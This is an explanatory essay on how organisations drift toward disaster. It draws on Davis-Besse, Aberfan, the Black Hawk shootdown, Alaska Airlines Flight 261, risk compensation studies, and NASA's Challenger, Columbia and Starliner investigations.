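In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse found a large hole in the steel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about 15 centimetres of it, and only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the pressure. The NRC estimated that this damage, together with faults it had found in the emergency cooling system, had added about six in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over the year before the plant shut down. That was six times the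 threshold for a significant precursor, although nobody had been hurt.

The NRC published its preliminary estimate in 2004, after the hole had been found, so the analysis measured the severity of the near miss but did not predict it. Earlier signs, including boric acid deposits on the lid and rust in the plant's air filters, had not led anyone to find the hole. The estimates also depend on figures for human error that are as uncertain as those tested at Halden, and the model, like other fault trees, can leave out failures that nobody thought to include. But even a rough estimate lets a regulator treat a corroded reactor lid as more serious than a hundred minor injuries.

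### Success or warning?

People do not always treat a near miss as a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this on students and NASA staff in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a manager who made the same decisions in every case, but whose spacecraft mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed. In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on.

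Such confidence can be reasonable when nobody knows how dangerous storms are, because each safe passage is some evidence that the danger is low. But Dillon and Tinsley had told the participants the odds, so the earlier escapes should have made little difference.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on how it is described. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon asked people how they would prepare for a hurricane. People took fewer precautions when earlier storms appeared to be disasters that had not happened, and more when the description made clear how close they had come to happening. These were mostly imagined choices with little at stake, so the size of the effect in a real company is uncertain. Still, the experiments suggest that managers would respond differently to "the backup pump worked" and "we were one pump away from core damage", even though both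 accurately describe the same event.

### Why good warnings are usually wrong

Even managers who take every warning seriously have to deal with false alarms. Suppose that a disaster threatens one plant in 1,000 each year, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of those plants and in 5% of the others. Among 100,000 plants:

- 100 are heading for disaster, and the sign appears in 90 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the sign appears in 4,995 of them.
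- The sign therefore appears in 5,085 plants, of which 90, or about 1.8%, are heading for disaster.

There are about 55 false alarms for every true one. A manager who ignores the sign will almost always avoid a disaster, and will probably become more confident each time. After a disaster, investigators will usually find that the sign was there, and hindsight will make it look obvious. They are much less likely to visit the 4,995 plants where the same sign appeared and nothing happened.

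The warning is still useful, because it raises the estimated chance of disaster from 0.1% to 1.8%. Whether that justifies action depends on what the action costs. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected loss at a plant with the sign is about $18 million. A $1 million inspection that would reliably prevent the disaster is therefore well worth it, but closing the plant for a year might not be.

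An inspection can also act as a second test. If it is as accurate as the first warning and their errors are independent, a plant flagged by both has about a 24% chance of disaster. The inspection adds much less information if the inspector relies on the same faulty gauge that produced the first warning.

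## How does a safe operation drift toward disaster?

At Texas City and Davis-Besse, signs of trouble built up for years before anyone dealt with them. The British sociologist Barry Turner thought this was typical. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that large accidents take a long time to develop, and that the people responsible meanwhile hold on to beliefs about the danger that are no longer true. Later writers tried to explain why an operation becomes more dangerous during that time, and most pointed to ordinary pressures to save money and effort.

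### Turner's incubation period

Turner worked from 84 official reports on British accidents over 11 years. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) had already compared three of the inquiries in detail to find what they had in common.

In Turner's account, an organisation starts with sufficiently accurate beliefs about its hazards and with precautions that suit them. During the *incubation period*, people overlook or misunderstand events that contradict those beliefs. A *precipitating event*, such as a fire, then exposes the mistake, and harm follows. Rescuers and survivors hastily revise their view of the danger. Finally, an inquiry examines what happened, and people adopt new beliefs and rules, which Turner called *full cultural readjustment*.

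One of his three cases was Aberfan in South Wales. On 21 October 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid down a mountainside onto the village and its primary school, killing 116 children and 28 adults (Petley, 2016, *The Aberfan Disaster*). Iain McLean, a political scientist who studied the archives, says in a University of Oxford profile that miners had tipped waste above the village for fifty years, on sandstone with springs beneath it.

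Turner found several reasons why nobody acted. Mining engineers thought of danger as something underground, and British mining law barely covered waste heaps. A council engineer had written to the National Coal Board in 1963 about the danger to the school, but he was an outsider. Turner also identified a *decoy*, a visible problem that distracts people from a worse one. Most complaints had been about the wet, fine waste that washed off the heap, so many people thought the danger had passed when the colliery stopped tipping it there, even though the rest of the heap still stood on a spring.

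Turner also sorted overlooked information by the reason it had no effect. Sometimes nobody has it. More often, as SINTEF summarises his findings, someone has it but does not grasp its importance, or different people hold pieces that nobody puts together, or the information contradicts what the organisation already believes. Another heap had slid in 1939, about five miles from Aberfan, so the industry had the information it needed but had not turned it into a precaution at other pits.

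The readjustment was slow. According to the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*, the Coal Board wasted up to 76 days of the inquiry by denying liability that it had privately accepted. In 1969, Parliament passed a law on the safety of tips.

A Norwegian case shows how information can reach the right people and still have no effect. In January 2000, two trains collided at Åsta on a line without automatic train control, which would probably have stopped one of them at a red signal. The railway had moved the money for installing the system to other projects every year from 1993. Its traffic safety manager warned top managers about such lines in 1995, 1996 and 1997, but the managing director later told the inquiry that he could not remember receiving the memo. He believed the line was safe, and two years with unusually few fatal accidents had seemed to confirm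 it.

SINTEF also raises the serious objection to Turner that people may have no way to tell a decoy from the real danger until an accident happens. The wet waste at Aberfan was a genuine nuisance, and it was reasonable to deal with it. Turner knew about hindsight bias and warned readers not to judge decision-makers too harshly, as passages quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, show. But his warning does not help a manager decide which of today's complaints to follow up.

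### Rasmussen's boundaries

Turner focused on why people miss warning signs. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) asked why working practice itself keeps moving toward danger, and answered with a diagram.

We can picture the possible ways of running an operation as points in a space enclosed by three edges. Beyond the first edge, the operation costs so much that the company fails. Beyond the second, it demands more work than people can or will do. Beyond the third, it is unsafe. Managers push the operation away from economic failure, and workers push it away from exhaustion. Both pressures move it towards the third edge, and only concern for safety resists them.

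Conditions change from day to day, so people keep trying slightly different ways to do the job. Rasmussen compared this variation to the random motion of molecules in a gas. People tend to keep the variations that save time or money. Nobody knows exactly where the boundary of safe operation is, as *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) points out, so Rasmussen drew a second line inside it to mark where people believe it is. The gap between the two lines is the margin for error.

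Backup defences make the limit of safe operation harder to find. Suppose an alarm, a relief valve and an attentive operator all protect the same tank. A manager who stops testing the alarm saves money immediately and sees no change in safety, because the valve and the operator still work. Another manager may then reduce staffing for the same reason. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to wear away over time when cost pressure dominates. Reason used his mouse to illustrate this process but did not explain it.

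One person's safe limit can also depend on what someone else is doing. SINTEF gives the example of an offshore platform where one team opens a valve on the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, to drain the system for a repair. A second team elsewhere then releases gas into the flare, as it has often done safely. Each job is safe unless the other is in progress.

Rasmussen traced the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbours, cargo, passengers, schedules and crew, made by people who were each trying to save money in their own area. None of them could see how the decisions combined. He argued that preventing the last error would have done little good, because something else would probably have set off the accident later.

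If he is right, most people who cause accidents do not know how close they are to one. Wagenaar and Groeneweg's 1987 study of 57 accidents at sea, which SINTEF describes, supports this for captains. Only one captain had knowingly chosen a dangerous course over a safer one. Most of the others lacked the information, did not see a problem, or underestimated it. The study covered people on board, whose own lives were at risk. The managers who refused the *Herald* a warning light knew that a sister ship had sailed with its doors open, so ignorance is a weaker explanation of their decision.

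### The Black Hawk shootdown

Scott Snook, an American army officer and organisational researcher, developed a similar idea in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and controllers in a radar aircraft were responsible for both flights.

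Snook's explanation was *practical drift*. Planners write rules for situations in which units depend closely on one another. On most days the units work almost independently, so the rules seem needlessly strict, and each unit replaces them with habits that suit its own work. The habits cause no trouble until the units depend closely on one another again, and each then acts on a false idea of what the others are doing.

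Helicopter control is the clearest example. When an aircraft entered the no-fly zone, the route controller was supposed to hand it over to the zone controller. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, found that controllers normally skipped this handover for helicopters, which usually spent only a short time at the edge of the zone. On the day of the accident, the Black Hawks flew deep inside it. The route controller thought they were near the border, and the zone controller did not know about them. The fighter pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. They flew past the Black Hawks to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and fired.

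Snook blamed the missing handover on a broken computer terminal that had separated the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues disagree, because crews had kept helicopters with the route controller even when the two controllers sat side by side. That habit strengthens the case for drift, but Leveson and colleagues are inferring its origin when they say crews had "probably" adopted it to save effort. They also found that nobody had written a handover procedure for helicopters, so it is unclear what rule the crews had drifted from.

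Drift also fails to explain much of the accident. The helicopters' radios could not communicate with the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Fighter pilots had learned to recognise Black Hawks from photographs taken on the ground, which showed them without the extra fuel tanks these helicopters carried. A reorganisation in 1991 had abolished the post responsible for communication between the Army and Air Force staffs. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, but nobody fitted new radios until afterwards. Some of these problems arose when equipment or an organisation changed in one place but not another, rather than through people gradually taking shortcuts.

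### The jackscrew on Flight 261

In the Black Hawk case, habits drifted away from the rules, but in Sidney Dekker's main example in *Drift into Failure* (2011), the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, the rules themselves changed with official approval. The plane crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A long threaded rod called a jackscrew held the horizontal part of the tail in position. The threads of the nut around the rod had worn away for lack of grease, and the pilots lost control of that part of the tail.

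When the manufacturer designed the original aircraft in the 1960s, it recommended greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the intervals that the airline used:

| From | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

Each step increased the interval by no more than about 60%, but together the steps made it more than three and a half times as long. The last step replaced the flight-hour limit with an eight-month limit, so the number of hours depended on how much the aircraft flew. Dekker argues that people judged each extension against the previous one, which had caused no trouble, rather than against the original recommendation. The regulator accepted the changes, so an inspector looking for broken rules would have found little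 to object to.

A longer interval also makes a mistake more serious. If a mechanic misses one greasing, the screw goes without fresh grease for 1,400 hours when the interval is 700 hours, and for 5,100 hours when it is 2,550. The NTSB concluded that mechanics had missed the greasing or done it badly at least once.

As another defence, the airline measured wear periodically, but it had also lengthened the interval between these checks, from 5,000 hours to about 9,550. At the last check in September 1997, a mechanic found the wear at the permitted limit and called for a new nut. Colleagues repeated the measurement, got a lower figure and returned the aircraft to service. The next check was due in March 2000, after the crash.

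### Do people use up safety improvements?

If pressure to save money and effort pushes people towards the limit of safe operation, widening the safety margin may not help for long. Rasmussen expected people to adapt by using up the extra margin, and he mentioned anti-lock brakes as an example. Economists and psychologists were already debating whether drivers did this, under the name *risk compensation*.

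In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that safety measures can encourage risk-taking. He expected drivers to take more risks in cars that protected them better, because a crash would harm them less. Suppose that padding and seat belts cut a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%. If drivers then have 25% more crashes, just as many of them die (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and pedestrians are worse off because they face more crashes without the added protection. Peltzman compared American road deaths after the safety standards of the 1960s with the number he would have expected without them, and concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out almost all of the benefit. Critics replied that his result depended heavily on how he had projected the earlier trend and on which road users he counted.

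Gerald Wilde, a psychologist in Canada, went further with his theory of *risk homeostasis*. He proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to keep to it, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Safer cars and roads would then have no lasting effect on accidents per head unless people came to want less risk. American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the late 1960s and the early 2010s, which seems to contradict the theory. Wilde could answer that the target had fallen too, but nobody measures the target separately, so that answer would fit any result.

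The experiment that Wilde's supporters cite most often took place in Munich in the 1980s. A taxi company fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking. Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed the fleet through 747 accidents and found that the cars with the new brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been due to chance. Observers posing as passengers, who did not know which cars had the new brakes, reported that the drivers of those cars took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well. When the company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs, accidents fell.

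This is good evidence that professional drivers offset the benefit of one device, but it comes from a single company, and later American data are less clear. A government evaluation in 2009 found that anti-lock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes but reduced car crashes of all kinds by about 6%. Fewer pedestrians died, but fatal run-off-road crashes increased, perhaps because drivers could now steer while braking in panic. That would be a side effect of the device rather than a decision to take more risk.

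Seat belts provide a better test of Peltzman's argument, because they protect only the people in the car. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. If belts made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase, and deaths overall went down. The fall was smaller than the government had predicted, which may be because drivers compensated by driving less carefully or because the most dangerous drivers were the last to put on a belt.

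There is therefore no standard percentage to subtract from the expected benefit of a safety measure. An OECD expert group concluded in 1990 that adaptation usually reduces the benefit without cancelling it. The offset was close to zero for seat belts in Cohen and Einav's data and close to complete in the Munich taxis. In a 2000 review, James Hedlund suggested that people compensate more when they notice the measure, when it affects how they do the task, when they gain something by taking more risk, and when nobody controls their behaviour closely. All four conditions apply to a taxi driver with better brakes. A commuter with a seat belt gains little by driving faster and may forget that the belt is there.

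The same conditions probably matter in companies, though the studies of drivers cannot confirm this. Managers who install a more reliable pump may run it harder if that raises output. They have no similar reason to take more risks because the control room has a stronger wall. Rasmussen's claim that adaptation will "very likely" compensate for a wider safety margin is too strong as a general rule.

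### How well does the evidence support drift?

The theory's greatest weakness, shared with the search for latent conditions, is that its evidence comes mainly from accidents. Turner, Rasmussen, Snook and Dekker had no comparison group of similar organisations without accidents. Rasmussen wrote that court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters demonstrate a systematic migration towards accidents. The reports show that cost pressure preceded those disasters, but most companies are also under cost pressure when nothing goes wrong. Airlines routinely lengthen maintenance intervals, often because their records show that a part wears slowly, and very few of these changes lead to a crash.

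A study that followed many organisations forward in time would be a fairer test, but it would need an agreed measure of how close each one is to the limit of safe operation, and none exists yet. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes the difficulty for software systems. Many useful signals are shares of a whole, such as the proportion of effort that goes to each task. When one share rises, others must fall, so a standard alarm for unusual readings can go off when effort has only shifted harmlessly. Engineers also keep adding and replacing parts, so a measure can be out of date before the rare failure that would test it occurs.

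The theory also explains little about organisations that depart from their rules without getting into trouble. SINTEF recounts Mathilde Bourrier's study of maintenance at two French and two American nuclear power plants in the 1990s. At one of the French plants, workers could not reach anyone authorised to change a procedure, so they made small changes without telling managers. They kept their own slightly looser tolerances in personal notebooks and taught them to newcomers. At Diablo Canyon in California, engineers were on hand to revise a procedure when it did not fit the job, and at North Anna in Virginia the foremen could start a revision. Workers at both American plants followed the rules strictly.

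All three of these plants faced pressure to adapt, but they differed in whether the people responsible for the procedures found out about it. This suggests that drift depends on how an organisation handles exceptions as well as on cost pressure. However, Bourrier compared working practices, not accident rates, so her study cannot show which plants were safer. The American arrangement was also expensive, as staffing made Diablo Canyon's operating costs very high.

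Defenders of the theory can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Dekker does not claim to predict which company will have an accident or when. He accepts that drift is much easier to see afterwards, and that each step looked sensible to the people who took it. On this view, the theory is useful because managers who follow it add up small changes that they would otherwise approve one at a time.

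Rasmussen thought some operations could do better than that. In a nuclear or chemical plant, the risk analysis that justified the design already lists the conditions that must hold for the plant to be safe, such as how often each backup may fail. He proposed that operators treat these conditions as the edge of safe operation and check whether they hold in practice. He admitted that finding the edge in less structured work still needed research.

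The jackscrew was one of the easier cases because it had a numerical limit for wear, and the airline had a tool for measuring how close it was. The airline lengthened the greasing interval and also measured the wear less often, when it would have been more cautious to measure it more often until the effect of the change was clear. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the regulator review the maintenance intervals for critical parts and find those that airlines had extended without adequate engineering evidence.

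## Why did NASA lose two shuttles to faults it knew about?

NASA had better information about its space shuttle than the airline in Dekker's jackscrew example, which measured wear less often as the danger grew. Ships recovered the shuttle's booster rockets from the sea after almost every flight, and from 1981 engineers could see that hot gas was damaging the seals inside them. On 28 January 1986 one of those seals failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In 2003 NASA lost Columbia and another seven people after a piece of insulating foam hit the wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights. Both accidents had what Turner called an incubation period, but each time people had noticed the problem and repeatedly decided that it was safe to fly.

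### A backup that might not work

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, which crews joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, sealed each of these *field joints*, and putty was meant to keep the burning gas away from the rings. If the first ring (the primary) failed, the second was meant to hold.

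The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the problem to a test in 1977. Thiokol had calculated that pressure inside the booster would close the joint more tightly, but in the test the metal parts bent away from each other and the gap opened. Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, objected to the design. They warned of "catastrophic failure" in a 1978 memo and called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" in another in 1979. The Commission found no reply to these memos.

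In 1980 NASA classified the joint as 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. After more tests, Marshall removed the R in December 1982, because the backup, a second ring, might stop sealing once the joint opened. NASA's rules required a backup for a part like this, so managers approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several of them told the Commission that they had still expected the backup to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly, an exception the classification did not include.

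### How each finding became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. The table shows how NASA and Thiokol responded when it did.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 1.3 mm | No report at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded two primary rings | Acceptable, because a test ring had sealed with 2.4 mm missing |
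| January 1985 | Gas got past the primary rings in four joints and heated one backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and its backup lost 0.8 mm | A formal constraint on launching, which the project manager waived for every later flight |

The 1984 decision depended on Thiokol's calculation that a jet of gas could remove at most 2.3 mm of rubber, only about 5% less than the amount missing from the test ring. The calculation assumed that the ring would seal. The ring that failed in April 1985 did not seal, and it lost 4.3 mm.

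Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why that failure had not made Marshall doubt the same analysis for the field joints. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, answered that technicians had tested the failed joint for leaks at too low a pressure, so the putty could have hidden a ring that was not sealing. He said later tests used twice the pressure and would catch the fault.

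But the leak test was also part of the problem. It forced air through the joint, which could blow holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. In the Commission's list of flights, only one of the first nine had damage in a field joint. After NASA raised the test pressure for these joints in 1984, six of the next 15 did. Mulloy agreed that the test could cause the damage. NASA kept the higher pressure because it gave better proof that the primary ring could seal.

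The paperwork also understated the problem. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, found afterwards that Marshall had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have alerted his office. In December 1985 the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell proposed closing the erosion problem in Marshall's records, although he and his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

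### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for the morning of the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest joints on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, when gas got past four primary rings. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a conference call with managers at Marshall in Alabama and at Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

The engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold, hard rubber would take longer to seal the joint, by which time the backup ring might no longer work. He could not quantify the risk when asked. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

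Marshall's managers challenged him. One participant noted that gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but said he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

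Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that the motor would fail.

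When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich that night about bad weather at sea but did not mention the argument. Aldrich and the other senior officials who approved the launch therefore never heard about it. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The next morning, at about 31°F (−1°C), a field joint in the right booster leaked.

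### What the flight records could have shown

The participants did discuss temperature, but they used a plot of only the seven flights with damaged field-joint rings. The temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and the plot showed no clear trend. According to the explanation reproduced in Cherry's *Challenger*, the plot left out the flights without damage because people felt that those flights provided no information about the effect of temperature.

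In the full record, however, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones.

All four cold flights came after NASA introduced the stronger leak test, so the test could have caused the damage instead of the cold. But among the 15 flights that had the stronger test, all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warmer ones. Chance alone would produce that result about once in 90 times. These calculations slightly overstate the evidence, because people chose 63°F as the dividing line after seeing the results.

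The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) did a fuller analysis with the 23 flights. They used *logistic regression*, which fits a curve relating the probability of an event, here damage to a ring, to another quantity, here the temperature. They then estimated how often such damage would lead to a leak past both rings. At 31°F, the estimated probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13%. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F (16°C) would have reduced it to about 2%. There were six field joints, so if they failed independently, the chance for each at 31°F was about 2.3%:

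- 1 − (1 − 0.023)⁶ ≈ 0.13

The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because no shuttle had flown at anything close to that temperature. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this "enormous extrapolation" the crux of the problem. But the uncertainty was another reason to wait, and a manager could see without an exact figure that the launch was far outside NASA's experience.

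The engineers also had evidence from a laboratory test. A ring at 100°F stayed in contact with a moving metal plate. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. These results supported Boisjoly's argument but did not give him a probability of failure, since most flights at around 75°F had no damage in the field joints.

NASA had done little to work out how likely a failure was. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Yet managers expected hard numbers from the engineers who wanted to stop the launch.

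### A mistake or a gamble?

Many early accounts said that Marshall's managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to stay on schedule. The Rogers Commission came close to this view, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission found that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

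In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. She had studied thousands of pages of interviews and engineering documents and spoken to many of the people involved. Her explanation has three parts, which she restates in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024) and compares with her later work on air traffic control.

The first is the *normalization of deviance* among the NASA and Thiokol engineers who worked on the boosters. In 1981 they found damage that the design did not allow for, believed they had fixed its cause, and accepted the risk. The next flight had no damage, which seemed to prove them right. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Every part of such a new vehicle had problems, so this one did not stand out. Each decision looked routine, but over four years the engineers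 went from expecting no damage to flying after a primary ring had completely failed.

Vaughan's concept of a *culture of production* explains why NASA kept flying while it worked on the problem. NASA had persuaded Congress to pay for the shuttle by promising that frequent flights would cover its costs. Schedules and budgets became an ordinary part of engineering work. Nobody had to order the engineers to put the schedule first, because they already assumed that the shuttle should fly unless there was clear evidence of danger.

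*Structural secrecy* means that the way an organisation divides its work keeps people from knowing what their colleagues know, even if nobody is hiding anything. Before each flight, the engineers' analysis passed through several levels of review, losing detail on the way. In February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that cold weather had made gas more likely to get past the rings. The top-level reviewers that month saw one short reference to the damage as acceptable, with no mention of temperature. The muted telephone lines during Thiokol's private discussion had a similar effect. According to Vaughan, the engineers in Utah did not know that many people at the other sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

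Several facts are hard to reconcile with a deliberate gamble. NASA had postponed the launch that day because of crosswinds, so managers were willing to accept a delay. Hardy said he would not overrule Thiokol. Boisjoly himself testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures, because tests showed that the backup ring would seal in the first moments after ignition. Vaughan also points out that the Thiokol engineers' hurriedly prepared charts contained data that contradicted the 53°F limit.

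There is also good evidence that managers had enough warning to know better. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that the same failure in a field joint could cause "loss of human life". When Thiokol's managers changed their minds, one of their reasons was that the backup ring would hold, although under NASA's own classification it could not be relied on.

Vaughan overstates her case when she says the participants followed all the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office, and Marshall did not report this one. The silence at the end of the call was also not complete. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, testified that he argued with Mulloy during the private discussion and again after the conference. Mulloy and his superior therefore had reason to know that at least one person at Thiokol was still worried.

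The evidence suggests that Vaughan is probably right that the managers thought the joint would hold. They could still be at fault, because an honest belief can be negligent when someone has good reason to check it and does not. Mulloy had such a reason, since he had seen the April 1985 failure.

### Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the vehicle broke up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later fired foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 cm across.

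Under the original design, foam was not supposed to come off and hit the shuttle. Yet the board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had usable pictures. The damage was usually small, and technicians replaced the affected tiles after landing, so managers came to treat foam damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers let the next two shuttles, the second of which was Columbia, fly before they had finished investigating the strike.

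Engineers saw the strike in launch film the next day but did not know how bad the damage was. They tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers turned down or cancelled every attempt. Vaughan reports that the manager in charge dismissed some requests because they had not gone through the proper channels, and others because taking pictures would cause delay and "there is nothing we can do anyway". The board later concluded that if NASA had recognised the damage within about a week, it might have been able to send Atlantis to rescue the crew, although the attempt would have been risky.

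Without pictures, engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage. NASA had calibrated it with small pieces of debris, and the board estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger in volume. Crater predicted that the foam could go right through the tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests. As with the O-rings, they were relying on experience that did not cover the case they faced. The earlier tests had used small pieces, so they gave no good reason to expect the same error with a large one.

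The board said that the causes of the organisational failure behind Challenger had not been fixed. It found the same schedule pressure, acceptance of repeated damage, weak independent safety staff and poor communication with senior managers. Engineers again had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and this time managers had also refused them the pictures that might have shown it. The board's findings are not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she joined its staff and helped write the chapter comparing the two accidents.

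### Why the lessons did not last

Both accidents followed long runs of success, and it is hard to learn much from success when failure is rare. If each flight had a one-in-50 chance of disaster, all 24 flights before the Challenger accident would probably still have returned safely. Even with a one-in-ten chance, all 24 would have returned safely about 8% of the time. The near-miss experiments with NASA staff suggest that people may also treat a damaged vehicle's safe return as a success.

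Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied how the past failures and successes of orbital launch organisations worldwide were related to the chance that their later launches would fail. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from failure faded more slowly. The study was observational, so some of the improvement may have come from retiring unreliable rockets rather than from changes in how people worked. Most of these launches carried no crew, and failures were common enough for organisations to learn from them regularly.

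Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) found a less encouraging pattern among pharmaceutical companies. After a serious error, a company paid more attention to safety and made fewer such errors for a while. Its attention then gradually returned to other goals, and it began to forget what it had learned. This does not contradict Madsen and Desai, because knowledge that fades slowly can still disappear over the 17 years between Challenger and Columbia. But drug companies are very different from NASA, so the study does not prove that NASA went through the same cycle.

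Staff turnover is one way an organisation loses what it has learned. If 10% of the staff leave each year, only about 17% of the original group remain after 17 years. NASA also cut the shuttle workforce by about 40% in the decade before Columbia. Written rules can remain after the people who wrote them leave, but newcomers may not know which accident led to a rule or which new problems resemble the old one.

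An organisation can also learn too narrow a lesson from an accident. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the field joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and no booster caused another loss in the remaining 110 flights. But NASA did not apply the same suspicion to foam, which also caused repeated damage that the design did not allow for. The Rogers Commission had also recommended changes to management and safety oversight, but the Columbia board found that the safety organisation still lacked real independence. Boisjoly had already complained, in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had adequately reconsidered how it assessed risk.

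Meanwhile, pressure to keep to a schedule returned. By 2002 NASA had promised to finish a main stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. A long investigation of the foam that hit Atlantis would have threatened the deadline.

### The Starliner test flight

NASA recently investigated a mission that nearly went wrong, and the investigation can be used to look for the same mechanisms there. In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule. On the approach, five of its 28 thrusters stopped working properly, and the capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre. The crew docked safely after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

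According to Payload, a space news outlet, Starliner had serious thruster problems on both of its earlier uncrewed flights, but Boeing and NASA still said it was ready. NASA reported at the time that a joint review after the first flight had also found organisational problems at Boeing.

NASA's (2026) investigation, published in February, blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural problems. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency had let its goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts influence engineering decisions. This resembles Vaughan's culture of production, because a reasonable goal affected how people judged technical risk. WLRN (2026), a Florida radio station, reports that investigators found leaders "overly risk-tolerant", and that Isaacman linked more than 30 launch attempts to schedule pressure and "decision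 fatigue".

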